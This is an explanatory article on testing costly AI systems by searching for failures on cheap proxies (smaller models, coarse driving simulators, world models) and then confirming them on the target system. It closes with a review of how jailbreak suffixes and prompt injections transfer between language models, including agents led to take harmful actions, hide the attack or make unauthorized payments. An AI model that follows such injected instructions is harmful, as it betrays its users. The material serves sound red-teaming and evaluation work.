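# Searching for AI failures on small models and cheap simulators before confirming them on the full system

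## Searching on a cheap proxy and confirming on the real system

Proxy-based failure search is a way of testing AI systems that are expensive to run. Testers try many cases on a cheaper substitute, such as a smaller language model or a simplified driving simulator, then repeat only the failures on the real system. The approach borrows from engineering, where people have combined cheap and expensive computer models for decades. Testers now use versions of it on language models, software agents, self-driving software and robots.

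The reason to search on a cheap proxy first is to save money. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses prices from a public leaderboard for running three frontier models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. As of June 2026, one pass cost $715, $760 or $935 depending on the model, or roughly $1.40 to $1.90 per task.

Suppose a tester has 100,000 tasks of that kind and wants to know when a coding agent deletes files that the user asked it to keep. Running all of them at those prices would cost between $143,000 and $187,000, and the tester would have to pay again after every change to the model. If the budget covers only 4,000 runs and the agent makes this mistake on one task in a hundred, 4,000 tasks picked at random will contain about 40 of the 1,000 failures. The tester could instead run all 100,000 tasks on a cheap proxy and use the 4,000 expensive runs on tasks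 where the proxy failed.

The *target* is the expensive system whose failures matter. A *proxy* is any cheaper system that a tester runs in its place to look for those failures. *Fidelity* is how closely the proxy reproduces the target's behavior on the property under test, so the same proxy can have high fidelity for one property and low fidelity for another. *Screening* means running many cases on the proxy and flagging those that fail. *Confirmation* means running a flagged case on the target to see whether it fails there too. The same system can be a proxy in one search and the target in another. For example, a detailed driving simulator is a proxy for a car on a road, but it is the target when a tester tries scenarios in a coarser simulator first.

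Every case ends in one of four ways. The counts here are invented, to fit the 100,000 tasks above:

| | Target fails | Target passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proxy fails (flagged)** | 600 confirmed failures | 3,400 spurious failures | 4,000 |
| **Proxy passes (rejected)** | 400 missed failures | 95,600 passes on both | 96,000 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

A *spurious failure* is a case that fails on the proxy but passes on the target, and a *missed failure* is one that passes on the proxy but fails on the target. The *flag rate* is the share of all cases that fail on the proxy (here 4%), and it determines how many target runs confirmation requires. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that also fail on the target (15%), and *recall* is the share of the target's failures that the proxy flags (60%). Although 85% of the flagged cases are spurious, running the target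 on 4,000 of them finds 600 failures, fifteen times the 40 expected from 4,000 randomly chosen cases.

Overall agreement is a bad replacement for these ratios. The proxy in the table agrees with the target on 96.2% of tasks, but a useless proxy that passed everything would agree on 99%. The same problem occurs in real data. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both a coarse and a detailed simulator, which makes each scenario a *paired run*, meaning the same case run on proxy and target. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving program and 62.3% for another, but only 1.7% of scenarios, or about ten, failed in both simulators. The paper's text and one of its footnotes conflict on whether missed or spurious failures were more common, but on any reading both precision and recall are about a quarter or less.

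The target system can also give different results when the same test is repeated. Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, repeated 9,729 driving scenarios at their simulator's highest setting, and 1.52% gave a different result the second time. Language models that sample their answers at random can vary much more. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, count a scenario as a failure when its average outcome crosses a threshold, so that one bad run does not decide the result.

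### Kinds of proxy

When the target is a language model, the usual proxy is another language model, or *stand-in model*. It may be a smaller member of the same family, a distilled model trained to imitate a larger one's outputs, or a compressed copy of the target with its internal numbers stored less precisely or some parts removed. The stand-in runs the same tasks as the target. In an ordinary dense model, the computation per word grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so a model a tenth of the size needs about a tenth of the computation. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model with 7 billion parameters worked well for evaluating a target ten times larger.

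A cheaper model does not always make mass screening affordable. In *FutureSim* (2026), which tests agents on a replay of world events, one run cost about $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus, even though these were the inexpensive models in the study. At $50 each, 100,000 runs would cost $5 million. For agents that work over many steps, testers may have to shorten the task as well as use a smaller model.

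The test environment often accounts for much of the cost of testing an agent. An agent that manages email needs working accounts, realistic messages and some way to undo the damage between tests. A tester can instead have a language model play the email server, or the customer on the other end, and write plausible replies to whatever the agent does. The emulated server lacks the real software's rules and memory, so it may accept a command that a real one would reject. Emulation reduces the work of building and resetting test environments and the harm that a failed test can do. Running the agent itself still costs about the same, and running the emulator adds to that cost.

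Simulators of the physical world simplify physics, perception or both. In the detailed simulator that Sorokin and colleagues used for emergency braking, the driving software must detect a pedestrian from laser-scanner readings, and the car moves as a rigid body with realistic dynamics. The coarse simulator gives the software the pedestrian's true position and moves the car by a simple formula that treats it as a bicycle. Coarse runs were only 1.8 to 4 times faster across their experiments, and they cannot reproduce failures to detect the pedestrian.

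Parashar and colleagues used a different simplification for one of their driving tests: their proxy replayed a recorded drive, while in the target simulation the planner's decisions moved the car and changed what happened next. Proxy run times also varied between their tests. A run took 2 seconds for a four-legged robot and about 83 seconds for a robot arm, so they could run 2,000 proxy samples for the first robot and 110 for the second.

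The simplest proxy is the same simulator at a lower frame rate. Osikowicz and colleagues used a simulator that can update its world 60 times per simulated second. At 10 updates, a run takes a sixth as much computation. The roads and traffic are unchanged, but the car senses and reacts less often. In 92.5% of 1,000 random scenarios, moving between neighboring frame rates (10 to 20, 20 to 30, 30 to 60) changed the driving score by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is encouraging, but small changes between neighboring rates could add up over the whole range, and a figure for all scenarios is little evidence about the few that fail. The team also looked for road shapes or other features that would identify the scenarios sensitive to frame rate, and found none.

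A *surrogate*, finally, is a statistical predictor that testers fit to earlier test results. It guesses the outcome of a case without running an agent or a car, and many search methods use one alongside a proxy. (Some papers also call a stand-in model a "surrogate", which invites confusion.)

### Finding failures and estimating their rate

A tester may want a list of distinct failures to fix, or a number for how often the target fails. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat these as separate tasks. Finding a failure means producing a case x whose outcome f(x) violates the safety requirement. Estimating the failure probability means computing

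P(fail) = E[ 1{f(x) violates the requirement} ]

where the term in braces counts 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and E is the average over cases from some stated distribution, such as the traffic a car will meet in a particular city. A search for failures can do without that distribution. A rate means nothing without it.

In a search, a bad proxy mostly wastes money, because each spurious failure takes a run on the target system to rule out. Any failure confirmed on the target is real, however crude the proxy that suggested it. Missed failures don't make the list wrong unless someone treats it as complete. The more common problem is repetition. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that failure-search methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. When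 Parashar and colleagues removed the part of their method that rewards exploration, the search kept returning to the same failures. They therefore score a search on both how many failures it finds and how far apart those failures are.

The proxy's mistakes directly bias an estimate of the failure rate. The target in the table fails on 1% of tasks, but the proxy flags 4%, four times the true rate. Dividing the confirmed failures by all tasks gives 0.6%, which is too low because it leaves out the 400 failures that the proxy missed.

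An adaptive search, which uses earlier results to choose each new case, makes the problem worse because it concentrates on areas where failures are common. In the emergency-braking tests by Sorokin and colleagues, 2% of cases failed in the detailed simulator when the search ran only in the coarse simulator, 20% when it ran only in the detailed one, and 60% when their method chose between the two. The driving software was the same throughout. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues more generally that the harm rate measured by red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to provoke harmful behavior, depends on how testers elicit the behavior, sample the cases and score the results. The rate changes when any of those change, even if the model stays the same.

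Conversely, a proxy that helps estimate a failure rate may be of little use in searching for failures. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026), in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, point out that a proxy can be systematically wrong and still be valuable, so long as its outputs rise and fall with the target's. Running both models on the same inputs lets the tester correct for the error, as in the method of control variates. But the correlation may come mostly from ordinary cases. In one of the driving tests by Parashar and colleagues, the proxy's scores had a correlation of only about 0.15 with the predicted target scores in the regions where failures occur, and the proxy added little to the search.

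### Where the method comes from

The statistical methods grew out of engineering. In *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000) showed how to combine slow runs of a program's most complex version with faster runs of simpler versions. They used Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a prediction and an uncertainty for every untried input, and their example was an oil reservoir simulator with two versions. In this kind of work, an engineer usually builds the simpler version on purpose and knows what it leaves out.

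One neural network can serve as a proxy for another, even if nobody built them to share mistakes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made tiny changes to images that caused a network to misclassify them. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some with a different design or different training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, later argued that networks are vulnerable to such changes because they are close to linear, which would explain why the same weakness appears in networks with different designs and training sets.

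Carry-over between models was very uneven from the start. Szegedy and colleagues tested six classifiers of handwritten digits and found that images altered to fool one model produced error rates from 2% to 87% on another. The rate also depended on which model the images were made against. Images made against one simple linear classifier produced an 87.1% error rate on a near-identical one, but images made against the second produced only 11.7% on the first, hardly above its 10% error rate on unaltered images. Part of that gap may come from the size of the changes, since the more successful images were also more distorted.

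### The order of work

A full test on this plan has six steps.

1. Run a pilot. The tester draws some hundreds of cases, runs each on the target and on every candidate proxy, and fills in the two-by-two table. If the target fails on 1% of cases, 500 random ones will contain about five failures, too few to measure recall well. Sorokin and colleagues mixed random scenarios with ones from a search to get more failures into the sample, and collecting the pairs took 7.4 hours of simulation for one of their two driving programs.
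2. Choose the proxy. This means weighing precision and recall against the price of a run, and checking that the proxy beats spending the whole budget on the target.
3. Search on the proxy, and keep a record of how each case came to be chosen.
4. Confirm the flagged cases on the target, more than once where its behavior varies. Only cases that fail there count as failures.
5. Audit the rejected cases by running a random sample of them on the target. Sorokin and colleagues did this with scenarios that had passed in the coarse simulator, and 20% of the sample failed in the detailed one for emergency braking, 16% for highway driving.
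6. Estimate the rate, if anyone needs one, from cases that represent the target's actual use. The proxy can cut the number of target runs here through control variates or importance sampling (testing failure-prone cases more often and then giving each less weight). Without such help the cost climbs fast as failures get rarer. By Kaur's arithmetic it takes 299 runs without a single failure to rule out a 1% failure rate with less than a 5% chance of error, and a rate of 0.1% would take about ten times as many.

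## Testing whether a proxy is worth using

In a paired pilot, the tester runs the same cases on both systems and fills in the two-by-two table with the results before spending the main budget on the proxy. The cases should come from the pool that the full search will use. Both runs need the same task, starting conditions and definition of failure, because otherwise a difference in the set-up will look like a difference between the systems.

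The failure labels need checking too. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), an automated judge and human raters agreed on whether a language model's response was a failure only 80% of the time. Labeling errors do the most damage when failures are rare. If the target fails on 200 of 10,000 cases, a judge that wrongly marks 1% of the passes as failures adds 98 false failures. Running each case too few times can also produce wrong labels. A prompt that makes a model fail one time in ten will pass five runs in a row 59% of the time, so some proxy failures labeled "spurious" are target failures that haven't shown up yet.

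### Why the pilot must include cases that pass

Running the target only on flagged cases saves money and measures the proxy's precision, but it can't measure recall, because every failure the proxy missed is among the cases it passed.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) works through a medical example of this mistake. An imaging test flags 100 of 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of those and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal images and find disease in 5. Among biopsied patients, the test flagged 50 of the 55 with disease, a recall of 91%. But doctors biopsied only a tenth of the patients with normal images, so the 5 missed cases represent about 50. Scaling up the flagged group in the same way gives about 67 detected cases out of 117, which lowers the recall to 57%. Leaving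 out unverified patients also makes a test look worse than it is at identifying healthy people, according to the review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*.

The same scaling lets a pilot use fewer runs of the target. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes it for document searches, where the retrieved and unretrieved documents can have different sampling rates. A tester can likewise run the target on every flagged case but only on a random tenth of the rejected ones, then count each sampled rejected case ten times.

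### The cost of a confirmed failure

Let c be the cost of one proxy run and C the cost of one target run. Let p be the share of cases on which the target fails, f the share that the proxy flags, and r the proxy's recall, meaning the share of the target's failures that it flags.

Screening N cases costs cN. The proxy flags fN of them, and confirming those costs fNC. The target fails on pN cases, of which the proxy flags rpN. Dividing the total cost by the number of failures found gives

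cost per confirmed failure = (cN + fNC) / (rpN) = (c + fC) / (rp)

Running the target directly on random cases costs C/p per failure. Screening is cheaper when

(c + fC) / (rp) < C/p

Multiplying both sides by rp and then dividing by C leaves

c/C < r − f

A proxy saves compute only if the compute it uses per case, as a fraction of the target's, is less than its recall (r) minus its flag rate (f). A proxy that flagged 5% of cases at random would catch about 5% of the failures, so r − f measures how much larger a share of the failures a proxy catches than random flagging at the same rate would. If r equals f, the proxy saves nothing, even if running it takes no compute.

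Here is an invented example with C = 100, c = 1, p = 2%, f = 5% and r = 50%, applied to 10,000 cases:

| | Screen, then confirm | Run the target on everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy runs** | 10,000, costing 10,000 | None |
| **Target runs** | 500, costing 50,000 | 10,000, costing 1,000,000 |
| **Failures found** | 100 | 200 |
| **Cost per failure** | 600 | 5,000 |

Precision is only 20%, yet finding each confirmed failure takes less than an eighth of the resources that direct testing would. The proxy also misses half the failures. Screening more cases will turn up more failures of the kinds the proxy can reproduce, but it won't find the missed ones if they share a cause that the proxy lacks.

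Once a proxy is very cheap, improving its precision saves much more than lowering its price further. In this example, five-sixths of the screening money goes to confirmation, so even a free proxy would only cut the cost per failure from 600 to 500. Halving the flag rate without losing any recall would cut it to 350.

The break-even rule has another useful form. Let a be the false-alarm rate, the share of the target's passes that the proxy flags. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, use the fact that a classifier's flags come from two sources, real failures and false alarms:

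f = rp + a(1 − p)

Substituting this into r − f gives

r − f = r − rp − a(1 − p) = (1 − p)(r − a)

In the example, the proxy flags 400 of the target's 9,800 passes, so a is about 4.1%, and 0.98 × (0.50 − 0.041) = 0.45. Using the proxy therefore saves resources over direct testing if running it takes less than 45% of the resources needed to run the target.

Statisticians call r − a Youden's J. Collot and colleagues recommend it for choosing automated judges of language-model output, partly because it doesn't depend on how common failures are. In a search, J shows whether a proxy can reduce the cost per confirmed failure, but not which proxy reduces it most. In one of their comparisons, 83 of 1,000 responses broke the rules. Judge A caught 63 of these with 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 with 69 false alarms. Judge A has the higher J, but if both were proxies costing 1% as much as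 the target, judge B would cost 268 per confirmed failure and judge A 327 (with C = 100). Judge A would cost less only if both proxies cost more than about 12% as much as the target. Even at 1%, a tester might prefer judge A because it finds 16 more failures in the same cases.

The factor 1 − p matters when the target fails often. *WALL-SS* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a physical robot with a *world model*, a neural network that generates video of what the robot's cameras would see after each action. In 600 matched trials, the robot failed 332 times. The reported rates imply that the world model flagged 315 trials, 287 of them correctly, which gives a precision of 91% and a recall of 86%, far better than in the invented example. But r − f is only 34 percentage points, because more than half the trials failed and testing without screening would already find failures quickly.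 Even if the world model cost nothing to run, screening with it would cut the cost per failure by only about 39%.

### When the proxy is only slightly cheaper

Slow proxies have difficulty meeting the cost rule. The coarse simulator that Sorokin and colleagues used for emergency braking ran 1.8 times faster than the detailed one, so c/C is 1/1.8, or about 0.56. Screening would save time only if recall exceeded the flag rate by more than about 56 percentage points. If the target fails on 2% of cases, even a proxy of that speed that flagged every failure and nothing else would save only 42% of the testing time. Their other coarse simulator was four times faster than its detailed counterpart and would need a gap of 25 points. Measured recall was about a quarter or less for both driving programs, so plain screening would probably have taken longer than direct testing. A stand-in model that uses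 a tenth of its target's compute needs a gap of only 10 points.

Any cost that is the same for both runs moves c/C closer to 1. If a person has to read every transcript, at a cost of 10 on the scale above, a proxy run costs 11 and a target run costs 110. The proxy run then costs a tenth as much as the target run, rather than a hundredth.

The rule also assumes that the alternative is running the target on random cases. Random testing is a weak baseline if the tester could run an adaptive search on the target itself. When Sorokin and colleagues ran such a search for emergency braking, one test in five failed, so finding each failure took about five target runs, regardless of the failure rate among random scenarios. A proxy should have to beat the best target-only method the tester could realistically use.

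### Why agreement and correlation mislead

In the invented example, the proxy and target agree on 95% of cases, but a proxy that flagged 5% of cases at random would agree with the target on 93.2%. I calculated that figure with the formula that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses for the overlap expected between two unrelated models, which adds the chance that both pass to the chance that both fail: 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05. The first proxy finds half the failures and the random one finds a twentieth of them, but their agreement with the target differs by only 1.8 points.

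A common remedy is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It helps, but it also depends on how common each outcome is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Kappa was only 0.18, because 52 of the 53 agreements were the same verdict. When the paper instead split the agreements almost evenly between the two verdicts, the same 88% gave a kappa of 0.77. The four counts in the table are more informative than any of these summaries and take little space.

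The robot tests in *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) show that a proxy can estimate average success rates closely while getting individual outcomes wrong. The paper compares two world models on 105 recorded episodes from seven robot policies (programs that choose a robot's actions). The older model's estimates of the policies' success rates were off by 7.6 percentage points on average, but it reproduced none of the real successes. The newer one was off by 4.8 points and reproduced a third of them. The published percentages imply that only 9 of the 105 episodes succeeded, so a model that generated almost all failures would still come close to the right average. They also imply that the older model matched the real outcome in 93 episodes and the newer one in 92, so choosing by overall agreement would favor the older model even though it missed every success.

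Correlation has similar problems, and what it shows depends on which quantities are correlated. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between a world model's scores for eight robot policies and their scores on a real-world leaderboard. This is strong evidence that the world model can rank policies, but weak evidence about which episodes fail, because each policy contributes a single score. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the world model's ranking of five versions of a policy within each task was close to the ranking from real-robot trials, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, but 45 of the 332 real failures ended in success in the generated video. The world model overestimated success most for inserting one object into another, so a tester looking for insertion failures should expect a recall below the overall 86%.

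Scores for individual cases can also correlate well when the pass/fail labels differ. Suppose a car fails a test if it comes within 1 meter of a pedestrian, and a coarse simulator always overstates that distance by half a meter. The coarse simulator ranks every scenario in the same order as the full one, so their rank correlation is perfect, but it passes every scenario in which the true distance is between half a meter and 1 meter. Once a pilot has revealed the error, it is easy to correct by flagging every scenario in which the proxy distance is under 1.5 meters.

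Disorder among the worst cases is harder to fix. Suppose that the 20 lowest-scoring of 1,000 cases on the target are failures. If the proxy ranks the best 900 cases in exactly the right order but the worst 100 at random, the rank correlation is still about 0.999, but the proxy's 20 lowest-scoring cases will contain only about 4 of the 20 failures. The tester can catch every failure by flagging all 100, with a precision of 20%. No threshold gives higher precision on average, because the proxy's scores don't show which of the 100 are worst. Chaudhuri and Willcox make the same distinction for estimating failure probabilities, which requires the proxy's pass/fail labels to correlate with the target's, not just the raw outputs.

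A proxy and its target can both label a case a failure even though it failed in different ways. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared the stage at which robot policies failed in seven world models and in a reference environment. Policies with the same final outcome in both did not always fail at the same stage. A pilot should therefore record how each case failed. If the robot drops a cup in the proxy but never grasps it in the target, the outcomes match partly by luck and may no longer match with a different cup or table.

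### How much a small pilot can settle

If a pilot confirms 10 of 50 flagged cases, the estimated precision is 20%, with a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 11% to 33%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson and Bayesian intervals for small evaluations. In the paper's simulations, the usual textbook error bars were too narrow, and they shrink to zero width when every case has the same outcome.

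How precise that range needs to be depends on how close the two methods are in cost. If we use the invented costs and flag rate and treat the target's failure rate as known, the range implies that screening costs between about 360 and 1,070 per confirmed failure. Direct testing costs 5,000, so screening is cheaper across the whole range. If the proxy cost 40 instead of 1, screening would cost between about 2,700 and 8,000, and the pilot would not show which method is cheaper.

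Recall is much harder to estimate. Suppose the tester also runs the target on 50 rejected cases and none of them fails. The upper end of the Wilson interval for the failure rate among rejected cases is still 7.1%. In the example the proxy rejects 9,500 cases, so it could have missed as many as 678 failures, compared with 100 confirmed ones. The pilot would therefore be compatible with any recall from 13% to 100%.

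Sampling more rejected cases improves the recall estimate only slowly. Suppose the tester screens 1,000 cases with the proxy, then runs the target on all 50 that it flags and on 150 of the 950 that it rejects. This is equivalent to 21,000 proxy runs, against 101,000 for running every case on both systems. If 10 flagged cases fail, the estimated recall is 100% with no failures among the 150, 61% with one, and 44% with two. Cronin and Vickers found the same sensitivity in their medical example, where going from two missed cases to one raised the corrected recall from 77% to 87%. They also describe a published study of cervical cancer screening that reported a corrected recall of 100%, which they calculate would have been 70% with a single missed case.

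*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) illustrates how large a sample a precise estimate of recall can require. When 1% of documents are relevant, a reviewer may need a random sample of about 38,500 to estimate recall to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Few testers could run the target system that many times, and one who could might not need a proxy. A rough estimate is often enough to decide whether to use a proxy that takes very little compute, but not to promise that it catches a specific share of failures.

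Testers can add failures from an earlier search to a pilot, but then they can't take the precision directly from the table. The invented proxy has a precision of 20% when 2% of cases are failures. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would be 92% in a pilot where half the cases are failures. The tester has to recalculate precision for the real failure rate, using the formula for f above. This recalculation assumes that the proxy catches the added failures about as often as it will catch later ones, but failures found by searching on the proxy will be easier for it to catch than most.

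The pilot also costs money. Researchers who combine cheap and expensive models to estimate averages also have to decide how much to spend on a pilot. *Bayesian Covariance Uncertainty for Adaptive Pilot-Sampling Termination in Multi-fidelity Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) explains that too small a pilot leads to a poor plan for the remaining runs, while too large a one leaves little budget to carry it out. Stanley, Coons and colleagues (2026), in *Sample correlation adjustments for robust Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo under limited pilot sampling*, point out that the standard method then treats the pilot's estimates as if they were the true values. In a failure search, random pilot cases that fail on the target are real failures, found at the usual cost of direct testing, so they still count toward the search even if the pilot shows that the proxy isn't worth using.

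### When to run the pilot again

A new version of the target can invalidate the pilot's results. Suppose developers fix the 100 failures that the proxy helped to find in the invented example. The proxy missed all 100 that remain, so its recall on them is zero, down from 50% on the original 200, although the proxy hasn't changed. Its recall on new cases may be nearly as low if the fixes generalize. A tester who sees that the target no longer fails on the cases the proxy flags could easily conclude, wrongly, that the target is now safe.

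A new pilot is also needed when a safeguard changes. If developers add a filter that blocks 90% of failures to the target but not to the proxy, precision falls from 20% to 2%, and the testing budget needed per confirmed failure rises from 600 to 6,000. Screening may still be the better choice, since direct testing would now need 50,000 per failure. These figures assume that the filter blocks the same share of the failures the proxy flags as of those it misses. If the filter mostly stops the blatant failures that the proxy also shows, recall drops as well.

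The third reason is that an adaptive search starts among cases like those in the pilot and ends up in regions that the pilot barely sampled. Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier on paired runs to predict where their two simulators would agree. For emergency braking, its recall was 0.97 on the original data but 0.72 on cases drawn from the search. For highway driving, its recall hardly changed, from 0.76 to 0.74. The size of the drop is uncertain because the team checked only ten cases per configuration.

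A repeat pilot can take less work than the original. If the target has changed, the old proxy results are still valid, so the tester only has to rerun the saved cases on the target. If the search has moved to new cases, the tester needs new pairs of proxy and target results from there, including pairs for cases that the proxy passes. Ordinary confirmation runs will show a fall in precision, but not a fall in recall.

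## Whether attacks found on one language model work on another

Security researchers often take attacks that worked on one language model and run them, word for word, on another. The *transfer rate* is the share that also work on the second model. Researchers measure it mainly because an attacker might practice on a free model before trying a commercial one. A tester who looks for failures on a stand-in model also relies on transfer, so these tests are direct evidence of whether language-model failures carry over.

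Most of the attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of doing what its user asked.

### The claim that suffixes are universal

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used an automated search to find suffixes that made models comply when added to a harmful request. They ran the search on small open models, including two sizes of Vicuna, and then tried the suffixes on commercial chatbots. The best success rates were 87% on GPT-3.5, 66% on PaLM-2, 48% on Claude 1 and 47% on GPT-4, but only 2% on Claude 2. These rates count a request as a success if any one of several suffixes worked on it. Without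 a suffix, none of these models complied with more than 8% of the requests. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may be why the suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested on 13 open models whether attack suffixes found on some models work on others. They made three suffixes with each of three groups of source models from the original study, and measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful responses. The suffixes worked on some models, such as Guanaco-7B. But the average gain was zero on three models trained for safety on comparisons between better and worse answers. The study counted any drop as zero, so this average means that no suffix raised the rate on those models.

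Suffixes made on either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 also failed on the other. This counts against testing a small model in place of a larger one from the same family. However, the suffixes made on the 13-billion version had little effect to transfer, since they raised that model's own harmful-response rate by only 4 percentage points on average.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They concluded that the search failed to find transferable suffixes reliably, not that none exist. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* seems to conclude the opposite, calling a suffix made on one model with one request "inherently universal and transferable". Both could be right if a few suffixes work on many models and most don't. An attacker can keep only the best suffix, but a tester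 has to run the target on every case the proxy flags, so the average rate of transfer matters more to the tester.

Among newer models, results differ sharply between families. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) searched for similar attack strings on Qwen3-4B while it worked as an agent with tools for email, banking, travel and messaging. It kept only strings that worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, then ran each six times on seven other models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, which software checked by inspecting the accounts and files afterward.

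| Model | Strings made for one task | Strings made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B (source)** | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| **Qwen3-235B, thinking version** | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| **GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5** | Below 2% each | Below 2% each |

The strings worked 24.7% of the time on Qwen3-32B, about 40% of their success rate on the source model, where they also sometimes failed. Strings made to work across many tasks kept about three-quarters of their original success rate. So within the Qwen family, a model with an eighth of the target's parameters was usable for finding these attacks.

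Attack strings found on Qwen3-4B were nearly useless outside the Qwen family, even though GPT-5 was not immune to prompt injection. When Hofer and colleagues searched directly on GPT-5 for attacks written in ordinary language, the best method succeeded in 4.7% of runs and at least once on 30% of the task combinations. A tester who relied on the Qwen3-4B strings would have missed nearly all of these vulnerabilities. The study didn't replay the ordinary-language attacks on other models, so it doesn't show whether they would have transferred better.

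Attacks may fail to transfer even between closely related models. *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes made on a base model stopped working entirely on copies fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. But *Snare* is a defense against suffix attacks, so its copies may resist them better than ordinary fine-tuned models do.

### Attacks carry over better from strong models to weak ones

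*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents running on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply did not reveal the attack. The team then reran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, trying each one once on each of the 13 models and two others.

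Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to break. The 44 attacks in the sample that had beaten it worked on the other models at rates from 44% to 81%, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% worked on more vulnerable models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 had success rates above 10% on every other model except Claude Opus 4.5, where the rates were 1% to 5%.

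These rates come from single runs, and many attacks failed when the team repeated them on the same model they had succeeded on. A rate of 81% may therefore be close to the highest anyone could expect. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which may have raised the transfer rates.

Attacks that had beaten another model appear to have been at most three or four times as likely to work on Claude Opus 4.5 as participants' live attempts against it. In the replay, 2.5% of all the attacks, or about 67, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. These include at least half of the 44 attacks that had originally succeeded on it. Without those 44, the rate is at most about 1.7%, compared with 0.5% for the live attempts. The comparison is rough because many live attempts were drafts.

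*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the same asymmetry in a more controlled test. The researchers placed injected buttons and links on copies of six popular websites and counted a failure whenever the agent clicked one. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5 worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that had worked on DeepSeek-R1.

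All six models were tested on the same 630 cases, so their failures can be compared case by case. The published percentages imply that DeepSeek-R1 failed on 273 cases and GPT-5 on 80, with 71 in common. The transfer rate from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1, meaning the share of GPT-5's failures on which DeepSeek-R1 also failed, is 71 out of 80, or 88.8%. The rate in the other direction is 71 out of 273, or 26.0%.

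Transfer rates will therefore differ by direction whenever two models face the same cases and one fails more often. DeepSeek-R1 failed on 43% of cases overall and GPT-5 on 13%, so if their failures were unrelated, 43% of GPT-5's failures would still carry over to DeepSeek-R1 and 13% of DeepSeek-R1's to GPT-5. The actual transfer rates are higher by the same factor in both directions, about two, and this is the evidence that the models share weaknesses.

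Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that succeed on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The lopsided rates alone don't establish this, but another of their results supports it better. The full set of attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro 16% of the time, while the attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked at least 44% of the time on every other model. Some attacks therefore seem to be stronger than others across models.

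Even so, most successful attacks don't work on many models. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get an agent to make an unauthorized payment, and ran every attack on all 14 models. At levels 2 to 4 of the benchmark, 83 of 2,809 attacks succeeded on at least one model. Of those, 43 succeeded on exactly one, 28 on two, and none on more than five. Getting agents to request a payment carried over between models much more readily than getting them to complete one, so the measured rate of transfer depends on which of the two counts as success.

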